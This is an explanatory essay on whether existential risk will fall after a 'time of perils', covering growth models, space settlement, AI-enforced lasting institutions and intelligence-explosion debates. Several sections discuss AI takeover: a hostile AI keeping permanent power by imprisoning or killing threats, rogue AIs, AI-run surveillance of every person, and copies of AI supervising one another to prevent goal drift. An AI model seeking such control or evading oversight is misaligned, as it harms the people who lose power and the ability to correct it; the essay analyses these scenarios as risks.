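While people are poor, they put most of their effort into consumption, and risk rises. As they get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of assumptions the best allocation eventually drives risk towards zero exponentially, though risk may first rise for several centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving forever depends on how fast risk falls. If risk starts at 20% and halves every century, that chance is about 65%. If risk is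 20% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, it still approaches zero, but humanity is certain to perish eventually.

Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's conclusion from the model that faster growth increases risk in the short run but lowers the total probability of catastrophe. In the model, faster growth makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner.

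Aschenbrenner also noted that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increases the risk and research yields rapidly diminishing returns. The model therefore supports the hypothesis only for some values of ε and β, which nobody can measure from past existential catastrophes because there have been none. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with data. Such data may show that richer people want more safety, but not how much protection their money would buy against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

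The timescale is also a problem for pessimists. In an online discussion of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why many of the graphs span hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk usually talk about the next 20 to 100. If existential risk were 20% per century, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries to reach the part of the curve where risk is low.

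Thorstad first objects that the model wrongly treats consumption as the source of danger. Consumption does cause climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Replacing consumption (C) with technology in the risk formula would not necessarily repair the model. Technology is an input to production while consumption is an output, so results proved for one need not hold for the other. Technology also drives both sectors, so the same advances that help people make safety goods could increase the danger.

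He also doubts that moving people into safety work always makes humanity safer, and gives asteroids as an example. With present technology, extra workers can do little beyond stockpiling food, and full protection would require a way to deflect large asteroids. But Ord and others think developing this technology would be a bad idea, because people would probably also use it for mining or as a weapon, and those uses could be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

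The asteroid case is unusually favourable to Thorstad, because the natural danger from asteroids is so small that even a slight chance of misuse can outweigh it. Better air filters and faster detection of new diseases address a much larger danger and are hard to turn into weapons. His example still shows that a safety sector can create risks of its own, which Aschenbrenner's formula leaves out.

Finally, the model assumes that a society allocates its resources optimally, and Thorstad does not expect real societies to do so. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, including countries that pay nothing for it, so each country would prefer that others pay. Short election cycles and ordinary errors of judgement add to the underspending. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on existential risk.

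In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman made a related criticism. However rich a country is, it may still develop dangerous technology because it fears being conquered. Besides spending too little on safety, frightened countries would have more to spend on weapons as they grew richer. Shulman expects existential risk to fall close to zero, but he does not think high consumption is the key to this.

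### The revised growth model

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have since rewritten the paper. In the new version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they make technology the source of the danger, as Thorstad said it should be. They give two reasons to think that speeding up all technology equally would reduce the total probability of a man-made catastrophe. Humanity would spend less time at each level of technology, and would sooner become rich enough to want to give up a lot for safety. Only the second reason relies on the Kuznets curve.

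The new model also drops the separate safety goods. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk formula becomes δC^ε x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. They withhold the rest to reduce risk. If total output is Y, then C is xY, and the risk is proportional to Y^ε x^(ε+β). Suppose that ε and β are both 1, output grows a hundredfold, and people cut the share they consume from all of it to a twentieth. They would be both richer and safer, consuming five times as much as before at a quarter of the risk. If they kept consuming everything, they would face a hundred times the original risk.

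Removing safety goods takes out the part of the model to which Thorstad applied his worry that safety technology may itself be dangerous, but it does not answer that worry. The December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) still relies on technological solutions as one way for progress to lower risk, and an asteroid-deflection system would be one such solution.

Technology can also be dangerous in a way that growth does little to reduce. Holding nuclear arsenals is a state risk, which lasts as long as the arsenals exist. Running a hazardous new experiment is a transition risk, which people take once. Moving faster reduces state risk by shortening people's exposure to it. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that merely running experiments sooner leaves the cumulative transition risk unchanged. Going faster increases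 transition risk if the danger per year rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

Suppose that, at a normal pace, a series of experiments carries a total state risk of s and a total transition risk of k, both small. At g times the normal pace, the state risk falls to s/g. If the danger per year rises with the square of the pace, the transition risk grows to kg. The total, s/g + kg, is lowest when g is the square root of s/k. If s and k are equal, the normal pace is safest. If k is a hundred times s, the safest pace is a tenth of normal. The safest pace is never zero as long as there is some state risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found, but it can be very slow.

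Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a similar division in a model of how fast to develop AI. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing depends on how far AI capabilities move, not how fast, so slowing down adds state risk and helps only if people use the extra time to make the next advance safer.

The revision only partly answers the objection about optimal allocation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase risk if policy fails badly enough, or if the acceleration itself adds to the danger. Moderate policy failures need not reverse their result. But the competition among frightened countries that Shulman describes might count as an extreme failure, and the abstract includes no estimate of how likely such a failure is.

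More importantly for the hypothesis, the revised paper is mainly about whether faster growth is safer than slower growth. If faster growth lowered the chance of an eventual catastrophe from 99% to 95%, it would be well worth having, but humanity would still have a poor chance of a long future. A pessimist who wants to use the growth argument still has to show that risk will soon begin to fall, and will fall fast enough to make long survival likely.

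### Settling other planets

A single disaster can wipe out a species that lives on one planet. If humans lived on many planets, each with its own government and resources, it might take an unlikely series of separate disasters to kill everyone. Sagan concluded that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring, for the practical reason of "staying alive". The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that space colonisation is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long run, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars.

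Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect humanity well against natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Even if settlement also eliminated the risk from nuclear war and climate change, about 99% of the total would remain. Most of that comes from misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars, or that people who had released a pathogen everywhere on Earth could not send it to another planet.

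Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a disaster that started elsewhere. Thorstad replies that humanity will not be spread so widely for many millennia, which is too late for an argument that needs the perilous period to be short. He also notes that some writers think space settlement would increase the danger, for example by contributing to military conflict.

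A reader of the working paper thought Thorstad had underrated space settlement. The reader argued that if each self-sustaining colony could found another every century, the number of colonies would double each century and pass a million after twenty centuries. Thorstad thought this too fast, since the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The reader replied that colonies need not be on planets and could occupy asteroids or large artificial habitats within the solar system. The reader also argued that with perhaps ten colonies, a disaster that did not deliberately target all of them would have almost no chance of destroying them all.

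The reader also expected colonies to resist pandemics better than Earth does. People on Mars would live behind airlocks, monitor their environment closely, and have warning if people on Earth began to die. Thorstad accepted that this would help against an ordinary pandemic, and said that Covid-19 might well never have reached Mars. But pessimists worry about threats such as a virus that spreads silently to everyone and becomes deadly only later, and a group capable of making such a virus might also get it to Mars.

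Space colonies offer less protection when more of the risk they face is shared. Suppose ten colonies each face a 20% chance of destruction per century. If the dangers are independent, the chance that all ten perish in the same century is about one in ten million. But if a tenth of the danger comes from threats that would reach every colony at once, humanity's risk stays at about 2% per century however many colonies it founds. Reducing that risk to 0.01% would require shared threats to make up no more than 1 part in 2,000 of each colony's danger. A hostile AI able to travel between colonies would be a shared threat, and so would a group determined to infect everyone. Settlement could end the time of perils only if something else had already dealt with threats like these.

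The strongest reply is that self-sufficient colonies could preserve the knowledge and industry that survivors of a disaster would need to rebuild. A nuclear war might leave survivors who never managed to rebuild, and the same reader thought that people interested in existential risk tend to overestimate the chance of recovery. Colonies that helped survivors recover would reduce a real part of existential risk, though not the largest part on Ord's estimates.

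### The argument that Thorstad sets aside

Thorstad says in a footnote that he will not address the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. For instance, a single power might take charge of all humanity and keep existential risks in check, an idea he takes from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. He says that answering this argument would involve conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are difficult to deal with in one paper.

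He gave much the same reason in the online discussion, where several readers said they believed the hypothesis mainly because of AI. He said he was happy for people to read him as leaving the question open. He added that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to find out whether superintelligence would end the danger. His paper therefore should not count as evidence against the AI version of the hypothesis, except where his general burden of proof applies to it.

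The online summary of the working paper claimed more broadly that arguments which do not appeal to AI are too weak to support the kind of time of perils that pessimists need. One reader objected that Thorstad had rebutted only some particular arguments, which leaves open whether another could work without AI. The reader thought that institutions which reliably detect and correct their own errors, and so withstand political disasters, might be possible. But the reader admitted that nobody yet knows how to build them, and considered the AI argument by some way the strongest. Thorstad's final paper concludes only that the three arguments he examined are inconclusive.

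Several of Shulman's reasons for expecting safety do not depend on AI. Cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilisation might make civilisation immune to biological threats. Advanced technology might protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, and local production might let an economy regrow after a disaster. Thorstad does not discuss these reasons in his paper.

Thorstad also judges each argument by whether it could produce the whole reduction in risk by itself, but several partial effects might be enough together. If greater unity cut the risk by a factor of twenty, and wealth and better defences each cut it by a factor of ten, the risk would fall by a factor of 2,000, from 20% to 0.01%. That works only if the effects multiply and each applies to every major danger, including AI. On Ord's figures, perfect protection against everything except AI would still leave a risk of about 10%.

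An argument that relies on AI faces a similar difficulty in reverse, because AI would have to protect humanity from the other dangers to end the time of perils. Thorstad pointed out in the discussion that Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen human-made risks add up to about 8.6%, nearly as much as his estimate for AI. That 8.6% would remain if advanced AI merely turned out to be harmless.

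## The argument that advanced AI would end the dangerous period

Some people expect AI to end the time of perils. To do that, it would have to be harmless itself, remove the other dangers, and keep later AI systems from becoming a threat. One writer whom Bernard quotes expected a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely ending with humanity killing itself through synthetic biology.

An essayist took this further in late 2025, arguing that without advanced AI, humanity might survive another 100,000 years at about today's standard of living, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. The essayist concluded that never building AI would be almost as great a loss as extinction, and that pausing its development carries its own risk. A lifespan of 100,000 years implies a risk of about 0.1% per century, ten times Ord's estimate for all natural causes. Shulman has done more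 than most to explain how AI could make humanity safer.

### A single power that manages every risk

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which relies on what he calls a singleton. *What is lock-in* defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be an AI, a dictator or an elected world government.

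The case for a singleton, a single power governing the whole world, is that without one, countries arm against one another and underspend on safety. A singleton would have no rivals to fear. It would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so it would have good reason to pay for prevention, and it could ban a dangerous technology everywhere. Superintelligence could help to create a singleton, because a group whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might be able to take control of the world. Superintelligence could also supply the foresight and labour needed to watch for dangers.

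Thorstad's calculation about unity does little to weaken this argument, because it covers only how much those in charge would care about safety. A singleton could also do things that no country can do now, such as inspect every laboratory on Earth.

But a singleton would have to be extraordinarily reliable. A post-peril risk of 0.01% per century means an average of a million years between fatal mistakes, and no state has lasted a hundredth of that time. A singleton's mistakes would also affect everyone, and nobody outside it could correct them. If it had bad aims, its arrival might itself be an existential catastrophe.

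### Shulman's seven reasons

Shulman's case does not require a singleton. In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), he replied to a writer who expected existential risk to stay well above zero because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous tools keep getting easier to obtain. On the writer's figures, humanity could expect to last about another 8,200 years. Shulman thought it quite likely that the risk would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. The table lists his seven reasons, with the main gap in each.

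| Shulman's reason | How it would lower risk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology | Protect civilisation from natural disasters | Dangers that people create |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation | Keep pathogens from spreading | Dangers that are not biological |
| Advanced technology in neutral countries | Lets them live through a nuclear winter | The war itself |
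| Cheap local production | Lets small surviving economies regrow | Disasters that leave no survivors |
| Space colonies | Keep a local disaster from reaching everyone | Threats that can travel between colonies |
| Aligned AI | Blocks misaligned AI and many other threats | Flaws that many aligned systems share |
| Stable policies | Keep bans on weapons of mass destruction in force for billions of years | Bad policies that last just as long |

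Only the last two reasons mention AI, but advanced AI could speed up the other five by doing much of the research. Speed matters because, at a pessimist's estimate of 20% risk per century, an existential catastrophe would probably happen during a thousand-year wait for better air filters.

The biological defences would cut today's risk far more than protection against natural disasters would, though the latter would help determine how low the total risk could eventually fall. The biological defences might even work against the silent, delayed virus that Thorstad imagined. Routine genetic testing of air and blood could find such a virus before anyone fell ill, and good filters remove even unidentified particles.

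The reasons about nuclear winter and local production concern what happens after a disaster. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, but a neutral country able to produce food without the sun could survive. Shulman also expects industry to become more like information, which people can copy easily. A surviving town with the right designs and a few general-purpose machines could then make more machines.

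Someone in the same discussion questioned Shulman's claim about aligned AI, asking how it could fend off misaligned AI more than 99.9% of the time. They thought this threat alone might carry an extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century. Shulman replied that a misaligned AI is so dangerous today because it would have so much room to grow. He estimated that the solar system could support trillions of artificial general intelligences (roughly, AI systems as capable as people) for every human now alive, so the first AI to expand explosively could become vastly more powerful than everyone else.

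If aligned AIs had already expanded into the space open to a rogue AI, they would vastly outnumber any new rogue AI, and it would have no special advantage over them. AI police could probably detect it or prevent anyone from building it. Shulman adds that states already hold fairly strong monopolies on force, and that trustworthy AI in charge of military equipment could extend those monopolies to stop terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction.

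This argument is a good answer to the fear that a single rogue could outgrow everyone else, but a weaker answer to two other fears. A rogue might not need to grow if it could release something that killed people faster than the police could respond. The police also might not be independent of one another. If trillions of AIs are copies of a few designs, their numbers would not protect against a hidden flaw in one design, which could affect a large share of them at once.

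The last reason is about stable policies. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement. If that arrangement is stable enough to last for billions of years, the world has to reach it only once. But extinction is also stable, and the world might reach that first.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, and each century that humanity survives brings a chance s of reaching lasting safety. The probability of reaching safety before catastrophe is then

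0.8s / (0.2 + 0.8s)

If existential risk is 20% per century and humanity has a 1% chance each century of reaching lasting safety, it has less than a 4% chance of ever getting there. If the chance each century is 25%, the odds of ever getting there are even. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach lasting safety, so anyone who accepts both his estimate and the 20% risk must put the chance per century at 25% or more. That may seem reasonable to people who think AI could transform the world within decades. Without AI, it is hard to see what would make lasting safety so likely so soon.

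When asked how much risk would remain in a robust state, Shulman suggested about 1 in a million per century, on the order of the chance of meeting an alien civilisation. His estimate excluded divine intervention and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down, and he accepted that the latter was a weakness in his argument.

### How AI could make institutions last

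Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop the idea of stable policies in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their claim holds only if most of the world's economic and military powers back such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

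Institutions usually change or fall because outsiders attack them, leaders die, new technology favours different values, or supporters rebel. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a worldwide institution would face no foreign armies, and that AI systems need not age. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, the institution would not depend on people who might change sides.

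The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written laws leave out much of what their drafters would have wanted in new situations. An institution with AGI could instead store an entire artificial mind that had learned the goals in detail, and consult it in hard cases. It could also keep several digital copies and compare them to correct errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of storing a particular digit wrongly, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority are wrong about that digit is about 0.03% with three copies and less than 1 in 2 billion with eleven. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

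It would also have to keep acting on those goals, and this part of the argument is less secure because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution would only have to solve an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could forbid others from running faster and less reliable systems.

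An AI that began with the right goals might still drift from them as it learned about the world. To prevent this, an institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more, and many copies could judge a difficult decision separately and vote. In the extreme, the institution could halt technological and philosophical progress so that nothing new tested its values. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify every source of drift, but they think an institution could probably prevent nearly all of it.

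Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. If AI systems did all its essential work, people could not bring it down by going on strike and would have to attack it. To prevent attacks, it would need to control weapons of mass destruction, the growth of rival powers, and unauthorised departures into space. It might do this with limited surveillance, but Finnveden and colleagues also consider the cost of assigning an AI to watch every person.

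In 2022, renting eight of the leading AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. If software as capable as a person had existed, using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the yearly cost to between about $300 and $15,000, so money would not be much of an obstacle to such surveillance in a rich society.

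Getting countries to agree would be harder, because today a country that signs a treaty cannot be sure what its rivals' later governments will do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems that represented a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Each country could inspect the AI before handing over any power. This would reduce the fear of conquest, which Shulman argued, against Aschenbrenner's model, could drive even rich countries to build dangerous technology. But countries would have to trust one another enough to build the AI, and avoid attacking one another while they built it.

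Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by accepting complete stagnation. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Encounters with aliens are the most likely disruption, and the first is probably billions of years away according to the models Finnveden and colleagues cite.

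Holden Karnofsky was more cautious. He has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could fix the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, he counted this claim among the weakest points of his case and described his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-in* gives much more detail, but it establishes only that such stability is feasible and does not try to show that people would choose it.

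Stability would preserve bad institutions as well as good ones. An AI police force that could enforce a ban on nuclear weapons for a million years could also keep a tyranny in power for that long. Finnveden and colleagues say that stable institutions could pose an existential risk if their values were poorly chosen or too inflexible. They use "aligned" to mean loyal to the institution's goals, which may differ from what humanity wants. If a cruel regime used loyal AI to make itself permanent, the danger of further change would end, but the regime's permanence would itself be the catastrophe.

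Even a lasting institution might not protect people. Finnveden and colleagues argue that biological pandemics would not threaten a stable institution, mainly because AI systems are not biological. Such an institution could outlive every human being. For the time-of-perils hypothesis to hold, the institution must also aim to keep people alive and free, and must pursue that aim as reliably as it pursues its own survival.

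One proposed compromise is an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. This seems much better than fixing today's values forever. But the compromise also limits how safe the world can become, because voters who can improve the rules can usually also weaken them. If there were a 0.1% chance per century that people would repeal a vital protection and then perish, existential risk could not fall below 0.1% per century. A society may therefore have to choose between keeping its freedom to change and reaching the lowest levels of risk.

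### Does the power to destroy imply the power to protect?

Defenders can also argue from the pessimist's own belief that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. To do that, the AI would have to be able to defeat every army and get past every safeguard, so it could presumably also find a secret weapons laboratory, stop a terrorist, or disable a weaker rogue AI. Thorstad expected such a machine to reach even colonists on Mars. If so, the same machine with better goals should be able to protect those colonists from a few terrorists.

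The argument has some force against anyone who is confident that AI could destroy humanity but dismisses the idea that it could make humanity safe. But protecting humanity differs from destroying it, because a protector must stop every attempt. Suppose that an aligned AI stops 99.9% of attempts to cause human extinction, and that people or rogue AIs make one attempt a year. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a century is about 9.5%. To bring the risk down to 0.01% per century, the AI could miss only one attempt in a million.

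A protector can improve its odds by using several safeguards. If three independent safeguards each missed one attempt in a hundred, only one attempt in a million would get past all three. Aircraft engineers achieve very low failure rates partly in this way. But if one attempt in a thousand exploited a flaw that all three safeguards shared, the risk would return to about 9.5% per century. Attackers are also harder to guard against than engine wear because they can look for shared flaws.

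A protector could also reduce the number of attempts. It might control dangerous materials and stop people from training rogue AI, so that most plans never led to an attempt. The frequency of attempts in a world full of capable AI therefore matters as much as how many the protector would stop.

Many pessimists fear that AI will take power from humanity and keep it permanently. To do that, an AI would have to prevent every human rebellion and defeat every rival AI, indefinitely. Anyone who expects this already accepts that an AI could control the world without interruption, which is almost exactly the ability it would need to protect people for thousands of centuries. Someone who instead fears that an AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus need not accept that an AI could keep such control, because the attack would have to succeed only once.

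A pessimist about AI takeover can still point out that a hostile AI would have more ways to keep control, since it could kill or imprison anyone who might threaten it. A protector that respected people would have to leave them some privacy, some power and the ability to make mistakes, and people would have to agree to give it enough authority. The symmetry argument therefore gives the pessimist good reason to believe that AI could make the world very safe, but little reason to expect that people will build that kind of AI.

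### How low the later risk must fall

AI could make reducing existential risk more valuable in Thorstad's model by ending the perilous period sooner or by making the world safer afterwards. The two have very different effects. Suppose, as in his examples, that the perilous risk r is 20% per century and that an action cuts this century's risk by 10%. If the peril ends with this century, so that N is 1, the formula for the action's value simplifies to

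V[X] = frv / r_l

With a post-peril risk r_l of 0.01%, this gives 0.1 × 0.2 × v / 0.0001, or 200v. If the peril lasts two centuries instead of one, the value is 160v. Ending the peril a century sooner therefore raises the value by only a quarter, while each tenfold cut in the later risk multiplies it by about ten.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v |
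| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v |
| 0.001% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 269v |
| 0.0001% | 20,000v | 16,000v | 2,684v |

The length of the peril still matters if the alternative to AI is very slow. At a post-peril risk of 0.01%, shortening the peril from ten centuries to one makes the action about seven times as valuable, and shortening it from fifty centuries to one raises the value from 0.1v to 200v. Someone who thinks only AI could end the danger therefore has good reason to care how soon it does. But once the peril is expected to last only a century or two, shortening it further adds little, and the case depends on how low AI could push the later risk.

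The total later risk is roughly the sum of the remaining risks, so the largest matters most. If AI removed every danger except natural disasters, and those stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth at most 200v. To reach Shulman's 1 in a million, AI would have to cut natural risk by a factor of 100 and keep war, pandemics, rogue AI, bad government and anything nobody has yet thought of below 1 in a million too.

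His critic estimates a risk of 1% to 5% per century from misaligned AI alone, which would make the same action worth between 0.4v and 2v. At a risk of 1 in a million, it would be worth 20,000v. These values differ by a factor of at least 10,000 because the two sides disagree about how effectively aligned AI would control other AI. Even a long period of safety would do little to settle the disagreement, because humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years even at a risk of 1% per century.

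## The argument that high risk would continue after advanced AI

Shulman's critic doubted that AI police could stop nearly every rogue AI. Other critics argue that AI might never become capable enough to protect the whole world, or might put terrible weapons within everyone's reach. It might also remove one danger but leave others. Even if AI protected the world well at first, it would have to keep doing so for thousands of centuries.

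### Whether AI will become capable enough

Bostrom and others expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, because an AI that could do AI research could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such an explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that a long run of accelerating growth would follow and leave machines as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice.

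If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such rapid growth need very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. The number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If engineers can't speed up a step that takes a tenth of an algorithm's running time, they can't make the algorithm more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Chip makers face physical limits too, since their best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

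Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

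This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since supplied a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every few months since 2024. It is an imperfect measure of intelligence, but its growth weakens Thorstad's claim that performance grows only linearly.

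Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI becomes harder to improve. Bostrom treats the growth rate of machine intelligence as the design effort people and machines apply, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose AI does the designing, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, and intelligence rises exponentially. If the difficulty falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If the difficulty rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom defended the assumption of falling difficulty by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose about eighteenfold.

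Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback directly. They ask whether progress in AI could accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capabilities on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1

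Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Using existing data for the other two terms, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in AI capabilities on a standard index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

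Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% against a required 15%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If it stayed at that strength, and staff and computing power kept growing at the same rates, algorithms would in the long run improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The companies themselves also report rapid change. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a growing AI share of research does not by itself show sustained self-improvement. Cunningham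 and colleagues would like laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be better evidence.

They also warn that acceleration could be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer quickly, without improving as fast at other work. A protector would need those other abilities to inspect laboratories and keep the peace between governments, because the results of that work can't be checked so quickly.

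Anyone who doubts that AI will become so powerful should also lower their estimate of the danger from it. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's argument for an AI catastrophe relies on a sudden leap that lets one system dominate the world. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete for power and people have time to react. Even if AI never becomes powerful enough to do much harm or good, Ord's estimates for the other human-made dangers add up to nearly 9% per century. If the risk stayed at that level, the Simple Model would apply, and reducing the risk would have only modest value.

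The best reply to Thorstad is that AI could end the period of high risk without an intelligence explosion. In his own model, it makes little difference whether AI ends the danger in five years or in eighty, because both fall within the first century, and even a delay into the second lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about a fifth. Nor does the AI need to be vastly more intelligent than people. Finnveden and colleagues' lasting institution requires only human-level AI, which Thorstad is willing to grant, and millions of such systems could do a great deal to guard against threats. His objection is much stronger against the idea that one AI would suddenly take charge of the world than against Shulman's picture, in which many aligned systems gradually occupy the space that a rogue AI would need. Defenders of that picture still have to show that large numbers of human-level AI systems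 could keep every danger under control.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Even if developers build AI that does what its users intend, some users will intend harm. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate about whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) would escape human control distracts from the main danger, the power ASI would confer.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people who have no symptoms, and evades vaccines. An AI aligned with humanity's interests would refuse. Nielsen doubts that every AI would keep refusing, because armies, open-source developers and people who prize the pursuit of truth would disagree about what an AI should refuse. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made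 an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than safe ones, because understanding the world is a single clear goal, while safety requires people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

Some people want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo grew to more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to start the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It lacked the competence to kill far more, and Nielsen fears that ASI would give similar groups that competence.

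The question behind this scenario is whether a "recipe for ruin" is possible. Nielsen uses the term for a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that such a recipe exists. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria and might escape immune defences. Several scientists who had worked towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Another candidate is a very simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought one was possible. Much like Sagan, he believed that every civilisation must pass through a nuclear crisis that destroys some and lets the others spread across the universe.

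If a recipe for ruin exists, aligned AI would have to stop people from using it as well as behave well itself. Suppose that everyone alive could use the recipe and that one person in a billion tried each year, or about 800 people a century. Keeping the risk at 0.01% per century would mean letting no more than one attempt in eight million succeed, a limit eight times as strict as the one needed if there were only one attempt a year.

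Nielsen offers what he considers the best reply to his own argument. People could screen orders for genetic material, control the machines that make it, and use police and intelligence agencies to catch plotters, with help from ASI. Societies have usually dealt with new technologies by fixing problems as they arise, and he expects this to work in the short run. He doubts it will work for longer, because ASI might make discoveries faster than institutions could respond, and because some weapons are far easier to use than to defend against.

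Nielsen's first reason assumes the rapid progress that Thorstad disputes. A critic cannot easily hold both that AI will improve too slowly to protect anyone and that it will improve too fast for institutions to adapt. The second reason is stronger, but how strong depends on the weapon. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a homemade nuclear bomb, and Nielsen suggests this is because the necessary uranium or plutonium is so hard to get. A protector could therefore guard the material without restricting what people know. This would be much harder with a virus, which needs far less material and makes copies of itself.

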